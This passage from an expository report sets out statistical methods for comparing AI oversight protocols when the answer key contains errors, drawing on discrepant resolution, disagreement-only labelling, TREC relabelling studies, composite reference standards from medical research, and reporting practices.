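Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether sampling agreements removes the bias of discrepant resolution. By simple arithmetic, it does if the adjudicator is perfect, but a fallible one will overturn some correct answers. Suppose she gets 5% of questions wrong, whichever side is right. A sample of 200 of Y's agreements contains about seven real errors, but she will also overturn about ten correct answers. The estimates fall to 83.8% for X and 89.1% for Y. Y still leads by 5.3 points, but both estimates are about four points too low. A second adjudicator could recheck the overturned agreements and reverse most of the mistaken ones. This recheck would not catch real errors that the first adjudicator missed, but that does little harm here because she will have missed less than one on average.

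Small samples also leave the error rate quite uncertain. Li and colleagues checked 20 agreements and overturned none, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Finding no errors in 200 agreements would have lowered that limit to 1.5%.

### Comparing only the answers that differ

Experimenters who only want to know which protocol is better can do without the key. Questions that X and Y answer the same way don't affect the gap between them, so the adjudicator needs to see only the ones on which they differ:

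Y's lead in true accuracy = (questions only Y gets right − questions only X gets right) / *N*

In the example, X and Y differ on 50 of the questions with a wrong key, and Y is right on all 50. On the other 900 questions, Y is right on nine more than X. Y therefore gets 59 more questions right in total, a lead of 5.9 points however much their mistakes overlap. The adjudicator sees both answers in random order, without being told which protocol gave each answer or which answer matches the key.

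This review can't measure either protocol's accuracy, because nobody examines the 869 or more questions on which they gave the same answer. Y in fact makes about half as many mistakes as X, but a protocol that is right 45.9% of the time would have the same lead over one that is right 40% of the time. A developer can use the result to choose between protocols, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough.

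Software engineers use the same shortcut when they update a machine-learning model. In the system described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), people label only the items on which the old and new models differ. If the models differ on a tenth of the items, people do a tenth of the labelling. The reduction can be much larger, according to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), because old and new versions typically agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs. The paper's result covers only scores that depend on the answer alone. If experimenters also score overseers on their stated confidence, two protocols can agree on an answer and still earn different scores.

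For some other measures, the differing answers alone aren't enough to compare two classifiers. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for F1, the score that the TREC Legal Track used. Two classifiers sort ten items, four of which are truly positive. They differ on three items, which the first calls positive and the second calls negative. Only one of those three is truly positive, so the second classifier gets one more item right overall, whatever the correct labels for the other seven. But if both classifiers rejected all three remaining positives, the first has the higher F1, by 0.20 to 0. If both accepted all three, the second leads by 0.86 to 0.80.

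Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then examined 3,200 pairs of real classifiers on sets of 500 items. In about 79% of pairs, labelling only the items on which the classifiers differed was enough to pick a winner, with a tolerance that the choice might be up to 0.01 worse than the alternative. For the other pairs, they also labelled some of the agreements, chosen to narrow the possibilities quickly. The method needed an average of 75 labels per pair, 55 of them for the differing items. An experiment that ranks protocols by F1 could therefore label the differing answers first, and label some of the agreements only if the ranking is still undecided. The guarantee assumes that every label is correct.

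Medical researchers have used the same cancellation. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* had a definite diagnosis only for women who tested positive on at least one of three tests. The total number of ill women was unknown, but it cancels when one test's sensitivity is divided by another's, so the study could compare the tests by ratios. It also reported absolute figures, on the grounds that a woman who tested negative on all three almost certainly had no disease. Experimenters can't make the equivalent assumption about overseers, who may all have learned the same outdated fact.

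Sometimes no adjudicator can say which of two answers is right, but the consequences of acting on them will show which was better. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, describe a trial for this situation. Every patient takes both tests, the researchers choose at random which test will guide each patient's care, and they follow up only the patients whose results conflict. In one example from the medical literature, this design needed about a quarter as many recruits as a conventional trial, which randomly assigns each patient to one test or the other. Hooper and colleagues recommend making the random choice before the tests, partly because doctors who have seen two conflicting results may be unwilling to leave the choice to chance.

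Experimenters could run a randomised trial of an oversight protocol if its judgements lead to actions with visible results. For instance, two protocols might review the same proposed changes to software. When one accepts a change and the other rejects it, the experimenters follow one of them at random and record how many faults appear over the next month. The trial needs no expert opinion, but it takes time and is acceptable only where a wrong decision does little harm.

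Comparing differing answers can go wrong if the adjudicator shares one protocol's misconceptions. If she learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key, she may side with X on many of the 50 flawed questions where only Y is right. Thirty such mistakes would put X ahead by one question, even if she made no others. As with the question about Jupiter and Saturn, hiding the key from her wouldn't help, because she needs sources that the people who wrote it didn't have.

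### Relabelling everything

A team with enough money can ask new judges to label every question, whether or not anyone disputed the key. This avoids selective correction, and researchers can reuse the new labels for future protocols. Search engine researchers have used this method for decades.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, came close to fully relabelling a 2019 collection from TREC, the conference series behind the Legal Track. The collection has 43 search queries and thousands of short passages, each graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Eight academics, two for each query, regraded every passage with an original grade of 1 or more, along with 800 of those graded 0, making about 9,000 judgements. They knew that other people had already graded the passages but didn't know the grades, and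 they had to use a restricted search engine so that they wouldn't find them online.

The new judges often disagreed with the old grades, and 13% of the 800 passages originally graded "not relevant" received a higher grade. Yet the search systems stayed in much the same order. Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the new ones averaged 0.88, meaning about 6% of pairs of systems switched order. Ellen Voorhees's study of older TREC collections had found a τ of 0.89.

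The systems whose ranks changed most used large language models or had learned from their output. Some dropped several places, including a few in which GPT-4o reordered the results of a simple keyword search. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned recent systems to the original judges' opinions, because so many papers measure progress on this collection. To check, they treated the new judges as a search system and scored their average grades against the original ones. The judges scored 0.81 out of 1, and the best published systems had already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably be predicting the original judges' opinions rather than finding better passages.

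New labels are not necessarily more accurate than old ones. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined the reader as a patient's brother or sister, and the other imagined someone with medical knowledge. They graded the passages very differently, and neither was wrong. Relabelling a collection with queries like this is useful for checking whether systems keep their ranking under different judges, but it doesn't show how accurate any system is.

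Relabelling factual questions can be expensive and still repeat the original mistakes. Suppose three new experts label all 1,000 questions in the running example, and their majority vote becomes the new key. Each expert is right 95% of the time where the old key is right, but only 30% of the time where it is wrong, because they share the outdated beliefs of the people who wrote it. Their vote would correct about 22 of the 100 errors and add about seven new ones. After 3,000 judgements, X would still lead by about two points. Experts with better sources would help far more by reviewing only the 59 to 131 differing answers.

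### Combining sources by a fixed rule

When no single source is reliable, experimenters can combine several using a rule they choose in advance. Medical researchers call the result a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes two basic rules. Under an "any positive" rule, a patient counts as ill if at least one component test is positive, which catches more illness but raises more false alarms. Under an "all positive" rule, every component test must be positive, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more illness. To avoid incorporation bias, the test under evaluation must not be one of the components.

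For an answer key, the components could be reviewers who each check every entry. Suppose that each reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong entries and 5% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to one another's and to those of X and Y. These are the expected results for the two-option example:

| Rule for changing an entry | Errors corrected | Sound entries spoiled | Wrong entries left | Y's lead on the new key |
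|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change it | 0 | 0 | 100 | −4.1 points |
| Both of two reviewers reject it | 49 | 2 | 53 | 0.8 points |
| At least two of three reject it | 78 | 7 | 28 | 3.7 points |
| Either of two rejects it | 91 | 88 | 97 | 4.8 points |

The last rule leaves almost as many wrong entries as the original key, but its estimate is the closest to Y's true lead of 5.9 points. This is because the errors it introduces lower X's and Y's scores by about the same amount, while the original errors favoured X. The cautious rule, which requires both reviewers to object, produces a key with far fewer errors but keeps half of those that distort the comparison. Experimenters who want to rank protocols may therefore need a different rule from those who want the most accurate key.

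All these figures would be worse if the reviewers shared blind spots. A second reviewer who always agrees with the first adds nothing. Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise choosing components that examine different aspects of a disease and hiding each result from the people who interpret the others. They also warn against adding too many components to an "any positive" rule, because the later ones find few new cases and mostly add false alarms.

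Researchers who choose a rule after seeing the results can pick one that suits them. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend specifying the rule before the study begins and planning to test how much the conclusions depend on it. They also ask researchers to report how many patients had each combination of results, so that readers can apply a different rule. For an oversight experiment, that would mean publishing each reviewer's verdict on each question.

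Statisticians also use latent class analysis, which needs no rule or adjudicator. It treats the truth as unknown and estimates each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among at least three tests. Alonzo and Pepe object that it usually assumes the tests make unrelated mistakes. They imagine three tests that never give a false positive but all miss the same fifth of infected patients, in a population where half are infected. All three tests are positive for 40% of people and negative for the rest. A model that assumes unrelated mistakes would estimate that 40% are infected and that the tests are perfect. It would similarly overrate three overseers who had learned the same outdated fact. More elaborate models allow for shared mistakes, but the FDA warns that models that fit the data equally well can give very different estimates.

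### Answers that need no expert opinion

Experimenters can avoid many disputes by choosing questions whose answers don't depend on an expert's judgement. For example, they can ask overseers whether a proof written in a formal language is valid. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of such a proof, then supplies an answer key that can't be wrong because of an expert's outdated beliefs. Xu and colleagues' computer-generated pictures of shapes have the same advantage.

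A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and may do it badly. An overseer who notices that the formal version is easier than the intended problem has found an important flaw in the translation, but she will lose a point if the question was only whether the proof is valid.

In subjects without formal proofs, experimenters can plant errors in otherwise sound work, as Dong and colleagues did with the AI judge's scores in the EduPanel study. Because they know where each planted error is, they can reliably measure how many of these errors overseers find. Their count of false alarms is less reliable, because the rest of the work may contain errors nobody planted. If the test counts only planted errors as errors, an overseer who reports a different genuine mistake, such as the one about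 cell division in the EduPanel videos, would lose a point for a false alarm.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, since the person planting them has to recognise them as errors. Mechanical checks can't be used for most questions of law, medicine and policy, where supervisors are most likely to need help and experts are most likely to disagree. A protocol that does best on formal proofs may not do best on medical advice.

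Experimenters can still use questions whose answers are certain to improve the other procedures, by mixing them with the disputed questions to test the adjudicator. If she decides a share *q* of the test questions correctly, experimenters can correct for her mistakes by dividing the observed gap between two protocols by 2*q* − 1. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time would find a gap of about 4.7 points between X and Y, and dividing by 0.8 restores the true 5.9. The correction works only if the test questions are as hard as the real disputes and she is equally likely to err in favour of either protocol.

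### What to report

Whichever procedure they use, experimenters can let readers judge the result by reporting a few details:

- Give the scores on both the original key and the revised one, as counts as well as percentages, and give each key a version number. Philippov and colleagues never edit their corrected word-sense key in place, so any later corrections will appear as a new version and earlier results will still be reproducible.
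- State whose disagreements could lead to a review, how many each side appealed, and how many agreements the adjudicators checked. If they checked a sample, explain how it was drawn.
- Describe everything the adjudicators saw, including indirect hints. Philippov and colleagues hid the key's answers from their lexicographers, but the software highlighted the senses that earlier annotators and automatic systems had found plausible. The researchers told them not to treat the highlights as hints, and acknowledged that the highlights might have influenced them anyway.
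- Count the questions that nobody could settle, and say why. For *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), researchers inspected 100 disputed labels and sorted them into four groups: labels to change, labels to keep, tasks so ambiguous that several labels were defensible, and cases with too little information to decide. Report the scores with the unsettled questions counted each way. If 20 of the questions on which X and Y differ were unsettled, the gap could move by up to two points in either direction.
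- Publish the rules for selecting questions, sampling agreements and changing entries before the adjudicators start work, and explain any later departure from them. Small choices matter: if Philippov and colleagues had required five configurations of GPT-5.5 to dispute a label instead of six, the lexicographers would have had another 59 labels to review.
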